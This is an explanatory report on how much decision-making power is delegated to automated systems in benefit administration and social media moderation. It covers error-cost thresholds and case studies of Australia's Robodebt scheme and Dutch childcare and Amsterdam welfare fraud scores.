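# How much decision-making power to give AI systems in social media and social security

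## The decisions at stake and the ways of sharing them with machines

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make a decision about a person, or to take a step that largely settles it. Benefit agencies and social media companies both use it. An agency's software may work out who qualifies for public money, how much each person receives and which claims to investigate. A company's software orders the posts in each user's feed and looks for posts and accounts that break the company's rules. The argument in both fields is about delegation and human oversight. Delegation is how much authority over a decision the organisation gives to the system. Human oversight covers all the ways people control the system, which are setting its rules, testing it, reviewing cases, changing it and switching it off.

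### The decisions

Four decisions matter most in social security. The agency decides whether a person is eligible, and then how much they receive, which usually depends on income, rent and who lives in the household. Later it may select the claim for investigation, and after that it may suspend payment or demand money back as a debt. Selection can harm people even though nobody has lost any money at that point, because those selected have to prove their case a second time, and someone who can't find two-year-old payslips may end up with a debt.

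Much of the software in benefit offices handles work that comes before a decision. The OECD report *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence in Social Security* describes a platform at Kela, Finland's social security institution, that reads and sorts the documents people attach to their claims. In 2024 it handled over 16 million attachments and saved an estimated 38 person-years of work. The platform does not decide eligibility, though a misfiled rental contract could presumably still delay a claim.

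The most common decision on social media is ranking, in which software scores each candidate post and orders the feed by score. Removal takes a post down. Account penalties range from a temporary limit on posting to a permanent ban, and an appeal determines whether the earlier decision stands. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, also covers demotion, where a post stays up but fewer people see it. Demotion is hard to correct because, as Leerssen points out in *An end to shadow banning?*, users can observe a removal or suspension for themselves but may see no sign of a demotion.

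### Fixed rules, trained classifiers and language models

Fixed rules are instructions written by people, such as "if income is below this line, pay that amount". The same inputs always give the same answer. Catalonia uses such a system for households behind on their energy bills. It gathers the household's data, checks them against the legal conditions for continued supply and fills in a report for the energy company. The OECD counts this as AI even though the system doesn't learn from data, so calling a system "AI" reveals little about how it works. Robodebt, the Australian debt scheme, also ran on fixed rules.

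Such systems have their own ways of failing. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness and machine learning, notes that programmers may make mistakes when they turn a policy into code, or fill gaps in the policy with their own judgement. The software also takes in only the facts it has fields for. One system for allocating state-provided caregivers had a field for foot problems, and an assessor entered "none" for a client because the client was an amputee.

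A trained classifier gets its rule from past cases that engineers supply with labels (fraud or no fraud, breach or no breach). Training finds the patterns that best separate the labelled groups. The output is usually a risk score, an estimate of how likely a new case is to be wrong, fraudulent or in breach. If the labels record what earlier officials decided, the classifier learns to copy those decisions, including their mistakes.

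Frota (2026), in *Social Protection Rights in the Age of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, separates simple statistical formulas, which a person can read and recompute, from machine learning models, whose logic exists only as learned weights. These models are often more accurate but harder to contest, and their errors can affect some groups more than others. *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), a study of Australian welfare administration, cites research on a Flemish tool for predicting long-term unemployment, which found that jobseekers born abroad were 2.6 times more likely to be wrongly classed as high-risk.

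Large language models are the newest of the three. Developers train them on huge quantities of text to predict what comes next, and the resulting models can follow written instructions. A platform can give a model its harassment policy and a post, and ask whether the post breaks the policy. To change the rule, the platform can rewrite the instructions instead of labelling thousands of new examples. The model can also give reasons for its answer, though fluent reasons don't prove that it reached the answer that way.

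### Degrees of delegation

Since at least the 1970s, engineers have used scales to describe how work is divided between people and machines. The best-known scale, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) developed in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, has ten levels. According to *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024), the levels differ in whether the machine suggests, recommends or decides, how it informs the person, and whether the person decides, approves or vetoes. Five levels are enough for benefits and social media. The examples in the table are invented.

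| Degree | In social security | In social media |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The machine advises | Software suggests an amount and an official decides | Software shows a moderator which rule a post may break |
| It selects cases for a person | A risk score picks claims for an investigator | A classifier fills a moderator's queue |
| It decides unless a person objects | A new payment rate starts on Friday unless an official stops it | A post comes down in an hour unless a moderator keeps it up |
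| It decides and a person hears appeals | Software refuses a claim, and an official looks again if the claimant asks | Software suspends an account, and a moderator looks again if the user asks |
| It decides alone | Software stops a payment, and nobody has the job of looking again | Software orders a feed |

Germany's Federal Employment Agency uses a tool, ADEST, that is a clear example of a machine giving advice. It reads job advertisements from employers and proposes standard entries for the agency's database. Staff see each suggestion beside the original advertisement, with a confidence score, and can accept, change or reject it. The agency estimates that this cut the time per advertisement by over 60%, from more than ten minutes. The stakes are low because a wrong entry misdescribes a vacancy but does not cause anyone to lose a benefit.

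When an AI system selects cases for review, a person still decides the selected cases, but the system determines which cases nobody looks at. If a fraud score never picks a certain kind of claim, investigators will find no fraud in those claims, and the next round of training data will contain none either.

Similar scoring tools can have different amounts of power in different countries, so a description of the software alone does not show how much power it has. Australia's Job Seeker Classification Instrument sorts unemployed people into bands by their risk of staying unemployed, and *The Automated Welfare State* reports that caseworkers have little scope to override the band. Caseworkers in Germany, Switzerland, Greece and Slovenia also use profiling tools but keep ultimate control.

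The standard vocabulary does not help much either, because sources use different terms for the same arrangement. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) describes a nurse who must approve or override a model's output before anything happens as "over the loop", while *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses "in the loop" for a system that cannot finish a task without human confirmation. However, the *Guideline* usefully counts an automatic fraud detector as having a person "on the loop" only as long as people can override its decisions afterwards.

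Human involvement can be more limited in practice than the rules suggest. Users cannot appeal a demotion they never learn about, so a platform that demotes posts without telling them is deciding alone, even if it offers appeals. Serbia's Social Card registry, launched in 2022, was semi-automated, but it reduced social workers' discretion to check a family's circumstances by visiting. Frota, drawing on Amnesty International's research, puts the number of people it excluded at 22,000 to 27,000, often because of outdated or misclassified data, such as records of cars long since sold for scrap.

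### Where the two fields differ

A person who meets the conditions for a benefit is legally entitled to it, and Frota lists a right of appeal among the state's obligations. Governments often also have a legal duty to act on a rational basis, partly because a refused claimant has no other agency to apply to. Companies mostly have no such duty, and a user's relationship with a platform is based on a contract that the platform wrote.

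In Europe, legislation has narrowed this gap. The European Audiovisual Observatory describes a man whose account X restricted after wrongly associating one of his posts with child sexual exploitation. X at first sent him only a general reply that automated systems may have triggered the restriction. It later found that the post did not violate the user agreement and lifted the restriction. According to *Shadowbanned on X*, he went to court in Amsterdam, claiming that X had breached both his user agreement and the DSA's duties to give reasons and provide a point of contact.

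The two fields also differ in scale. A benefit office handles thousands of claims, or millions in a national scheme, while the large platforms handle billions of posts. Platforms in the EU must file a statement of reasons for each moderation decision, and the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* has shown 3.8 billion of these over 180 days, 43% of them fully automated. That is about 21 million a day, more than the number of attachments Kela sorted in all of 2024. The count is a poor guide to social media alone, because it includes every kind of online platform and, as a separate re-aggregation of the data also titled *DSA Transparency Database* shows, a few marketplaces dominate it. Still, nobody could hire enough people to review every decision in advance at anything like that volume, whereas an agency could do so for many benefit decisions, and the main question would be the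 budget.

Decisions also differ in how fully a mistake can be undone. Platforms can restore a post in seconds, and the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports almost 50 million reversals in two years. That figure doesn't give the error rate, since many people never challenge a decision and some wrong decisions survive a challenge. Nor can the platform restore the audience the post would have had that week, or the income lost by someone who sells through the account. A benefits agency can pay arrears, but that doesn't reverse an eviction. Australia's disability insurance agency dropped a chatbot called Nadia after piloting it, because of the risk that a single incorrect decision would disrupt a client's life. The worst benefit errors are generally harder to repair than the worst moderation errors, though a lost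 account can mean a lost livelihood and a late payment can be just a nuisance.

### False positives, false negatives and the hit rate

A hypothetical platform has 3 billion accounts, of which 300,000 belong to offenders. Its detector catches 90% of the offenders and wrongly flags only 1 in 10,000 innocent accounts.

The detector flags 270,000 offenders and misses the other 30,000, which are false negatives. It also wrongly flags one in ten thousand of the 2,999,700,000 innocent accounts, and these roughly 300,000 cases are false positives. The hit rate is the share of flagged cases in which something really was wrong. Here it is 270,000 out of about 570,000, or 47%, so more than half of the flagged people did nothing wrong.

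This happens because only 1 account in 10,000 belongs to an offender. Overall accuracy hides the problem. The detector is right about 99.99% of accounts, but so is a platform that flags nobody, which even makes slightly fewer errors (300,000 against 330,000). Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, note that a classifier that never predicts the rare class is usually hard to beat when that class is very small and all errors count the same.

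The platform can move the threshold, the score above which the system acts or sends the case to a person. Suppose a higher threshold catches 60% of offenders and flags 1 innocent account in 100,000. The share of flagged accounts that belong to offenders rises to 86%, and the system flags about 30,000 innocent people, but 120,000 offenders now get through. With a given detector, the platform can only trade one kind of error for the other, so it has to decide how bad each kind is to set the threshold.

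### The cost rule

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the standard principle, which is to take the action with the lowest expected cost. Suppose, again with imaginary numbers, that a wrongful penalty costs 9 and a missed violation costs 1. Let *p* be the probability that an account has broken the rules. A penalty does harm only if the account is innocent, so its expected cost is 9 × (1 − *p*). Doing nothing has an expected cost of *p*. The two are equal at *p* = 0.9, and a penalty is the better choice only above that. Ling and Sheng's general formula gives the same threshold by dividing the cost of a false positive by the sum of the two error costs, here 9 / (9 + 1). At *p* = 0.8, the platform should therefore not penalize the account, even though it is four times as likely to be guilty as innocent.

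If a reviewer is always right and costs 0.3 a case, review is better than doing nothing when *p* is above 0.3. It is better than an automatic penalty when 9 × (1 − *p*) is above 0.3, which means *p* is below about 0.967. Real reviewers make mistakes, which changes the calculation.

| Probability of a violation | Do nothing | Review | Penalise automatically |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 7.20 |
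| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 4.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

This is a version of a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states it for errors of equal cost. If each error costs 1 and review costs *c*, a case goes to a person when *p* lies between *c* and 1 − *c*. With *c* at 0.3, the band would run from 0.3 to 0.7. The high cost of a wrongful penalty extends it to 0.967. The band disappears if review costs more than 0.9, because either acting or doing nothing then always has an expected cost no higher than that of review.

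Using the same costs, penalising everyone the original detector flags would cost about 2.73 million units, nine times the 300,000 for doing nothing. Reviewing every flag would cost about 201,000, including the cost of the offenders the detector misses. So a detector that is far too weak to act on its own can still be very useful for selecting cases to review.

All of this assumes that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance, and often it doesn't. Elkan shows how a probability must change when the share of offenders changes. Suppose a detector is trained on equal numbers of offenders and innocent users and gives correct probabilities for that mixture. On a platform where 1 account in 10,000 offends, its score of 0.99 corresponds to a probability of about 1%. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases, where the model cannot tell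 the classes apart, from novel ones, which look unlike anything in the training data. A model can give a novel case a confident but meaningless score, so a system that sends only middling scores to a person will miss some of these cases unless it also tests for novelty.

Better data can improve the probabilities, but the costs of errors are value judgements that no model supplies. Ling and Sheng assume that someone has provided them, and Elkan adds that they need not be sums of money. In Ling and Sheng's examples of detecting cancer and bombs, a miss is far worse than a false alarm. Swapping the 9 and the 1 to reflect this lowers the threshold for acting without review from 0.9 to 0.1. A platform might reasonably want a low threshold for removing child abuse images and a high one for removing rude jokes. An agency that sets a threshold for stopping payments has likewise judged how much it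 matters if a family misses its rent, even if nobody there recorded that judgement as a number.

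## Robodebt and the automatic raising of benefit debts in Australia

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's federal government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover suspected overpayments of benefits. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits under the name Centrelink, estimated how much people had earned while on benefits and demanded money from those who could not show that the estimate was wrong. This way of calculating debts had no basis in social security law. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, published its report in 2023.

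Robodebt ran on fixed rules and used no machine learning. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Commission calling it "extremely rigid", since the rules stayed in place until somebody changed them.

### From tax record to debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, so a casual worker who gets no shifts for two weeks can receive help for those two weeks. Recipients reported their earnings to Centrelink fortnightly. Employers reported a yearly total to the tax office, and the employment dates they gave could be as vague as the whole financial year.

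The department had compared these two records since 2004. The comparison found roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so with the highest risk, according to the Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman's report, *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017). A compliance officer read the file and contacted the person. If that did not explain the difference, the officer required the employer to supply detailed pay records. The department could raise a debt only after that.

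Robodebt kept the comparison and dropped most of the investigation. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* describes the exchange of data, and the Commission's own overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), explains the rest:

1. The department sent the tax office a file of benefit recipients, and the tax office returned it with the income that their employers had reported.
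2. Software compared the employers' figures with what each person had told Centrelink.
3. Where the two differed, the person got a letter with instructions to go online and explain.
4. If the person didn't reply, accepted the tax figure or failed to explain the difference, the software divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights of the employment period. Often that meant all 26 fortnights of the year.
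5. Wherever this averaged income was high enough to reduce the benefit, the software treated the difference as an overpayment. The department then demanded it back, in many cases with a 10% penalty on top.

People still on benefits repaid their debts through deductions from their payments. Former recipients had to agree to a repayment plan, and those who did not respond could hear from a debt collector or lose their tax refund.

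Staff had previously used averaging only in limited circumstances, and often after the person agreed that the average matched their real income. Under Robodebt, averaging became the default when nobody supplied better income information.

### Why averaging created false debts

This example uses simplified rates. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, A$26,000 in total, and claims no benefits. She then loses her job and receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits for the remaining 13. While on benefits, she can earn A$150 a fortnight without any reduction (the "free area") and loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar she earns above that (the "taper").

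| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | (no claim) | A$75 |
| Supposed overpayment | A$0 | A$425 |

The averaged income exceeds the free area by A$850, and half of that is A$425. Over 13 fortnights, the supposed debt comes to A$5,525, or A$6,077.50 with the 10% penalty, although she reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

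Averaging could also understate debts. If someone on benefits earns A$300 one fortnight and nothing the next, the average is A$150, exactly the free area. The software would find no debt even if the person had hidden the earnings and owed A$75 for each fortnight worked. Glenn found both kinds of error among the complaints, but the department told him that it had never modelled how many debts were too high or too low. The formula works only for steady earners. According to ANU Reporter, Peter Whiteford analysed departmental data and found that almost no recipient with income had completely stable earnings.

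One of Glenn's cases closely resembles the example. Ms H left a job in November 2010, moved away and claimed unemployment benefit. Her tax record showed her in that job for the whole financial year, so the software spread her pay over the year, and she received a debt notice for A$5,874.53. She uploaded bank statements and her employment contract. A compliance officer reviewed the case and wrongly decided that she had worked there all year. A debt collector then demanded the full sum. When she asked whether Centrelink could contact her former employer, staff told her this was her responsibility. The department eventually reduced the debt to zero.

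### The reversed burden of proof

Under the old process the department had to find evidence of a debt, but under Robodebt recipients had to find evidence that they owed nothing. The department stopped using its legal powers to demand pay records from employers. Recipients could only ask for these records, and some employers had closed or refused to help. The scheme initially reached back about five years, although the department told people on its website to keep payslips for six months.

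Many people did not know they had anything to disprove. The department wrote to the last address it had, or to an online account that a former recipient might never open. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact, so officials had reason to expect that most recipients would have their incomes averaged. The designers also left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters to push people online.

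People who answered truthfully could still be told to repay money they did not owe. Mr S, a casual security guard, confirmed the annual income figure he was shown because it was correct. He did not know that the software would average it, and he received a demand for A$3,777.43, which the department later cut to zero. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so people could not see what they had to rebut. Legal scholars discuss this problem as one of technological due process.

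On the scale of delegation in the previous section, Robodebt sits at the level where the machine decides unless a person objects. The person who had to object was the alleged debtor, and no official was assigned to check the figure first. By 27 January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, which the Commission gives as 76% of those in the online system.

The reversed burden also made the scheme's error rate look better than it was. Critics pointed out that about 20% of people who received a letter turned out to owe nothing. Glenn replied that this was not an error rate, and that the old manual process had produced a similar share. But under the old process, officers had gathered evidence before raising debts against the rest. Under Robodebt, the other 80% included everyone who never answered, whether or not they owed anything. The similarity is also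 a little suspicious, because the old process had picked the riskiest cases and Robodebt went on to weaker ones, where we would expect a larger share of people to owe nothing.

### The warnings

The Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy. In late 2014, before the scheme began, its in-house lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with a law based on actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 ministers received a document that said the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that Cabinet approved the following month did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change.

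By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts, and one report concerned a young man's suicide. The Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then. Ministers instead attacked the critics, and the Department of Social Services obtained new in-house legal advice that supported averaging as a last resort but cited no statute or case.

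Glenn was investigating the scheme at the time. He criticised the letters, the website and the demands for old evidence, but concluded that the debts were accurate given the information the department had. He did not raise the question of whether the law allowed averaging. Ministers and officials then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. A later paper from his office, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017), acknowledged that the calculation was the same as before but used different information. This matters because a correct calculation still produces the wrong debt if the income used is wrong.

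Appeals did not stop the scheme either. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, set aside a number of debts because an average could not prove what somebody had earned in a particular fortnight. The department corrected those cases, did not appeal, and went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not easily learn of them. *The Automated Welfare State*, a chapter in Bednarz and Zalnieriute's *Automated States* (2023), estimates that tribunal review corrected only 0.05% of robodebts. In August 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, advised in a draft that the law did not permit this use of averaging. Officials never had the draft finalised or acted on it.

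### Amato, the refunds and the findings against officials

Two recipients challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, *Masterton*, the department recalculated the debt to nil from other evidence, hoping to end the case without a ruling. It also agreed to seek an opinion from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, who advised in September that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person's income had been steady. The government then settled the second case, *Amato*, and the court declared as part of the settlement that averaged income could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. On 19 November 2019 the responsible minister announced that the government would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone.

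In May 2020 the government promised to refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. According to the Commission, it repaid A$746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. These two sums probably overlap, because Mortgage Business puts the total unlawful debt at A$1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people. The minister Bill Shorten put the number of victims at 433,000 in The New Daily (2023), while the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000.

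Refunds did not compensate people for the distress or for the time without their money. The Federal Court approved a first class action settlement of A$112 million in June 2021, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. SBS reports that this settlement did not account for what the Royal Commission later uncovered, and the claimants' lawyers appealed in 2024. By November 2025 the two sides had agreed on a further A$475 million, which the court approved on 23 June 2026, according to *New robodebt class action settlement* by Services Australia, the department's successor. About 125,000 people had registered, so the average is about A$3,800 each. Some will wait until at least mid-2028 for an individual assessment.

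The budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through the scheme. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts Robodebt's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal" and found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. It made 57 recommendations, the last of which, on the secrecy of Cabinet documents, is unnumbered. Services Australia says the government accepted "all 56", at least in principle, so the agency's count seems to leave out the last one. Two recommendations deal directly with automation. They call for a consistent legal framework, with a clear route to review and published rules that outside experts can examine, and for a body to audit automated decisions. Australia's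 2026 automation proposals return to the legal framework.

The Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose report, *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026), found serious corrupt conduct by two of them. It found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while they were preparing the 2015 Cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, who included Scott Morrison, the minister for social services in 2015 and later prime minister. The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because key admissions made in its investigation are not admissible in a criminal trial, and the remaining evidence fell short of the criminal standard.

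### Automation or an unlawful policy

The Royal Commission, as IDM quotes it, considered that automation, "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". *The Automated Welfare State* argues instead that "automation as such has not been the issue", because computers had helped Centrelink staff for decades, and that the fault lay in a rushed design, poor governance and disregard for the law.

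There is good evidence that the unlawful policy could do harm without the software. From July 2015, a year before the online system started, staff applied the same unlawful method by hand to 100,000 discrepancies, relying on tax data to raise debts when people did not respond.

A separate Centrelink practice, income apportionment, supports the same conclusion. When reviewing past payments, the agency sometimes spread a person's pay across two or more benefit fortnights when the law did not allow it. *Miscalculation*, Klapdor's briefing for the Australian Parliament, reports an official estimate that the practice began more than three decades ago and may have affected 5.3 million debts held by about 2.9 million people. That is several times as many people as Robodebt affected, and agencies became aware of the problem only in 2020 and 2021. But the errors were usually much smaller, since apportionment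 moved income between neighbouring fortnights, while Robodebt could move it by most of a year. In Klapdor's example, the method creates a false overpayment of A$62.70 over two fortnights, and the Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision* gives a median affected debt of A$330.

The debts were wrong because the formula was unlawful, but it was automation that let the department send out so many so quickly. Staff had investigated about 20,000 cases a year, and from September 2016 the online system sent 20,000 letters a week. The department planned 783,000 interventions for the 2016–17 financial year, about 39 times the old number. It expanded to this volume after a limited release to around 1,000 people, without properly evaluating the pilot or the manual phase. Technical faults spread just as quickly. For example, the software counted some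 earnings twice because it failed to match employers' names.

Glenn notes that everyone who responded during the manual phase spoke to an officer, who could listen to their explanation and enter the right data. Automation also removed this conversation, so someone with an ordinary explanation, such as having left the job in November, had to work out alone that the dates mattered and where to enter them.

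The reversed burden of proof was a policy choice, since software could have sent requests to employers as easily as letters to recipients, but the expected savings depended on it. Glenn lists first among the main efficiencies that the department no longer asked employers for pay records. If it had kept asking, and had raised debts only on actual fortnightly earnings, it would have avoided most of the false debts, but staff would have had far more work for each case. The savings never reached the promised level, and the department had to bring in many temporary staff to answer enquiries.

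A lawyer quoted by IDM summed up the Commission's message as "there should have been a human in the loop". A human reviewer would have helped people like Mr S, whose problem a short phone call could have solved, but would have done less for Ms H, whose evidence a compliance officer had already considered and misjudged. Human review would also not have made the scheme lawful, because officers instructed to accept averaged income would still have raised, more slowly, debts that the law did not support.

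## Fraud scores in the Netherlands, from childcare benefits to Amsterdam's welfare model

The Dutch tax authority used software only to choose which childcare benefit claims officials should check, whereas Robodebt's software produced the debts themselves. The result was still a national scandal. Over six years the authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The affair pushed some families into poverty and led the government to resign in 2021. Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer score for its own welfare applications, and disclosed enough about the attempt for outsiders to check it.

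### The childcare benefit model

Childcare benefit covers part of what parents pay for a nursery or childminder. About 583,000 households receive it from Toeslagen, the benefits division of the tax authority. The Dutch privacy regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, described the division's risk model in its July 2020 report *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*.

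For most claims, software worked out the amount and issued the decision with no official involved. Toeslagen paid in advance and checked later, often much later. Paying first was a deliberate political choice, and criminals exploited it. One group brought people over from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. A shift towards fighting fraud had begun in 2011, and this case strengthened it.

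Toeslagen started using the model in 2013. It was a trained classifier, and it picked claims in five steps:

1. Staff supplied examples of correct and incorrect claims.
2. Training turned these into a scorecard, which gave points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare.
3. Each month the software applied the scorecard to all new claims and changes, and gave each one a risk score between 0 and 1.
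4. The 100 claims with the highest scores went to officials, who in principle checked everything above 0.8 and then the next highest.
5. An official checked the details, often by asking the parent for documents, and then released, changed or refused the payment.

The director of Toeslagen said the aim was to catch mistakes before the money went out, so that parents would not face large repayments after the end of the year. A high score could delay a parent's payment and lead to a request for evidence. The official handling the claim knew only that the system had selected the family, not which indicators had raised the score. If the cause was an unusually long trip to the nursery, a short call might have settled it, but the official did not know to ask about the trip. This made it hard to disagree with a score, and reviewers tend to defer to scores anyway.

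One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Not having it raised the score but could not produce a high score on its own. The regulator could document the indicator's use from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax authority said that use began in 2013. Toeslagen removed the indicator after retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors.

The model did not use records of second nationality, so someone with a Dutch and a Turkish passport counted as Dutch. Press coverage often says instead that the authority scored people for having two nationalities. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020), for instance, reported that over 1.4 million people still had a second nationality on file in May 2018 and that this affected their chances of getting the benefit. Toeslagen had no right to keep those records.

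Citizenship has some bearing on entitlement because a foreign parent must live in the Netherlands lawfully to qualify, but the indicator did not measure lawful residence. It gave the same points to a German parent registered in Utrecht, who is entitled to the benefit, as to a German parent with no Dutch registration, who is not. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens pointed out that Toeslagen could have combined citizenship with local registration or a residence permit. Because this less intrusive option existed, the regulator found that using citizenship alone was unnecessary and therefore unlawful. It also found the practice discriminatory, because nothing objective justified the difference in treatment, but considered the evidence insufficient for a finding of racial discrimination.

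### What the score did and what the law and officials did

The law on recovery determined the size of the repayments. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves. Until October 2019, the tax authority treated a parent who could not prove full payment as entitled to nothing for that year, and the highest administrative court supported this reading of the law. For example, a family with childcare costs of €10,000 might receive a benefit of €8,000 and have to contribute €2,000. If the parents could prove only €1,700 of their own payments, they were €300 short and had to repay the full €8,000.

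Officials added to the harm through a separate operation. From 2013, a team known as CAF looked for organised fraud, mostly by childcare agencies. It acted on tips from the police or health inspectors, or on signs such as many parents' accounts being accessed from one internet address. Staff then pulled the records of all the parents concerned, including their nationalities. In early 2014 they requested data on every recent applicant with Ghanaian nationality, and in another case on every recent Bulgarian applicant. Their own summary of the Ghanaian case recorded no link between nationality and abuse. The regulator found no evidence that nationality had ever been useful in these investigations, and judged this use of it also unlawful and discriminatory.

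CAF staff sometimes looked up the risk scores of parents in a case, but the tax authority said staff never used the scores to choose cases. Other inquiries blamed enforcement. The National Ombudsman called Toeslagen's approach disproportionately harsh in 2017, and an official advisory committee later concluded that the division had deliberately exceeded the limits on enforcement.

The algorithm appears to have played a smaller part in the scandal than the "leading role" Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* gives it. At 100 claims a month, the model would have sent about 7,200 claims to officials in six years. Even if every one had led to a false accusation against a different family, that would be about a fifth of the nearly 35,000 parents. This assumes that the monthly figure held throughout, which the regulator's report does not establish.

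The score still did harm of its own. It made parents without Dutch citizenship more likely to have to prove their case, and anyone who had to do so risked the all-or-nothing rule. It also looked for incorrect claims, which include honest mistakes, and the recovery rule could punish a mistake as heavily as fraud. The family in the example would have lost a few hundred euros and spent an afternoon on paperwork if the rule had been proportionate. Under the actual rule, even a perfectly fair score would have led to families being ruined, though they would have been a more representative group.

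Outside oversight was slow partly because the tax authority gave the regulator wrong answers. In July 2017 it said that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select parents for checks. The director of Toeslagen acknowledged in April 2019 that this was incorrect or incomplete. By then an employee, citing privacy rules, had deleted the results of the searches by nationality, so nobody could establish how colleagues had used them.

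The regulator imposed a €2.75 million fine in late 2021. It set aside its usual ceiling of €1 million per breach because the case was so serious, according to Out-Law News' *Dutch tax authority handed record fine for discriminatory data processing*. In a letter to parliament, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior finance minister, recalled endorsing the regulator's conclusions. A second fine of €3.7 million followed in April 2022 for a fraud blacklist that held 270,000 people, according to Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). The list had no legal basis, and EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* adds that much of the information on it was wrong. It covered far more than childcare benefit, though DutchNews.nl (2022) notes that some of the affected parents were on it.

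Neither fine compensated the parents. In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and those with larger losses could claim more. Officials had to assess the larger claims individually and were still doing so in 2025.

### Amsterdam's attempt to do better

Dutch cities pay welfare benefits themselves, and several have used scores to decide whom to investigate. Amsterdam and Leiden once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. Rotterdam suspended a later system after Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, found in 2023 that it was biased against women, parents and non-native Dutch speakers.

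Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 with these failures in mind. Caseworkers read each application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. The city wanted the Smart Check software to choose which applications to investigate, so that investigators would look into fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

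Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw obtained several versions of the model through a public records request. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* says that this required some trust, and that the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

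The designers chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that learns a separate curve for each feature, or fact about the applicant, and adds up the results, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of features. One applicant's score might rise because of four past addresses and fall because of a steady income. Staff can see how much each fact contributed, which the childcare officials could not. Smart Check used 15 features, including past benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can stand in for ethnicity.

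The training data were less carefully controlled. They came from 3,400 past investigations, so they included no applicants whom caseworkers had approved without an investigation. The city conceded that its labels depended on subjective judgement. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the benefit population.

That gap affects what the city's threshold of 0.56 means. Suppose half of the training cases deserved investigation but only 7% of real applications do. By Elkan's adjustment from the first section, an uncorrected score of 0.56 would then correspond to a real probability of about 9%. Most of the people the city investigated would have nothing wrong with their applications, even if the city believed each application was probably faulty.

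### The claimants' objections

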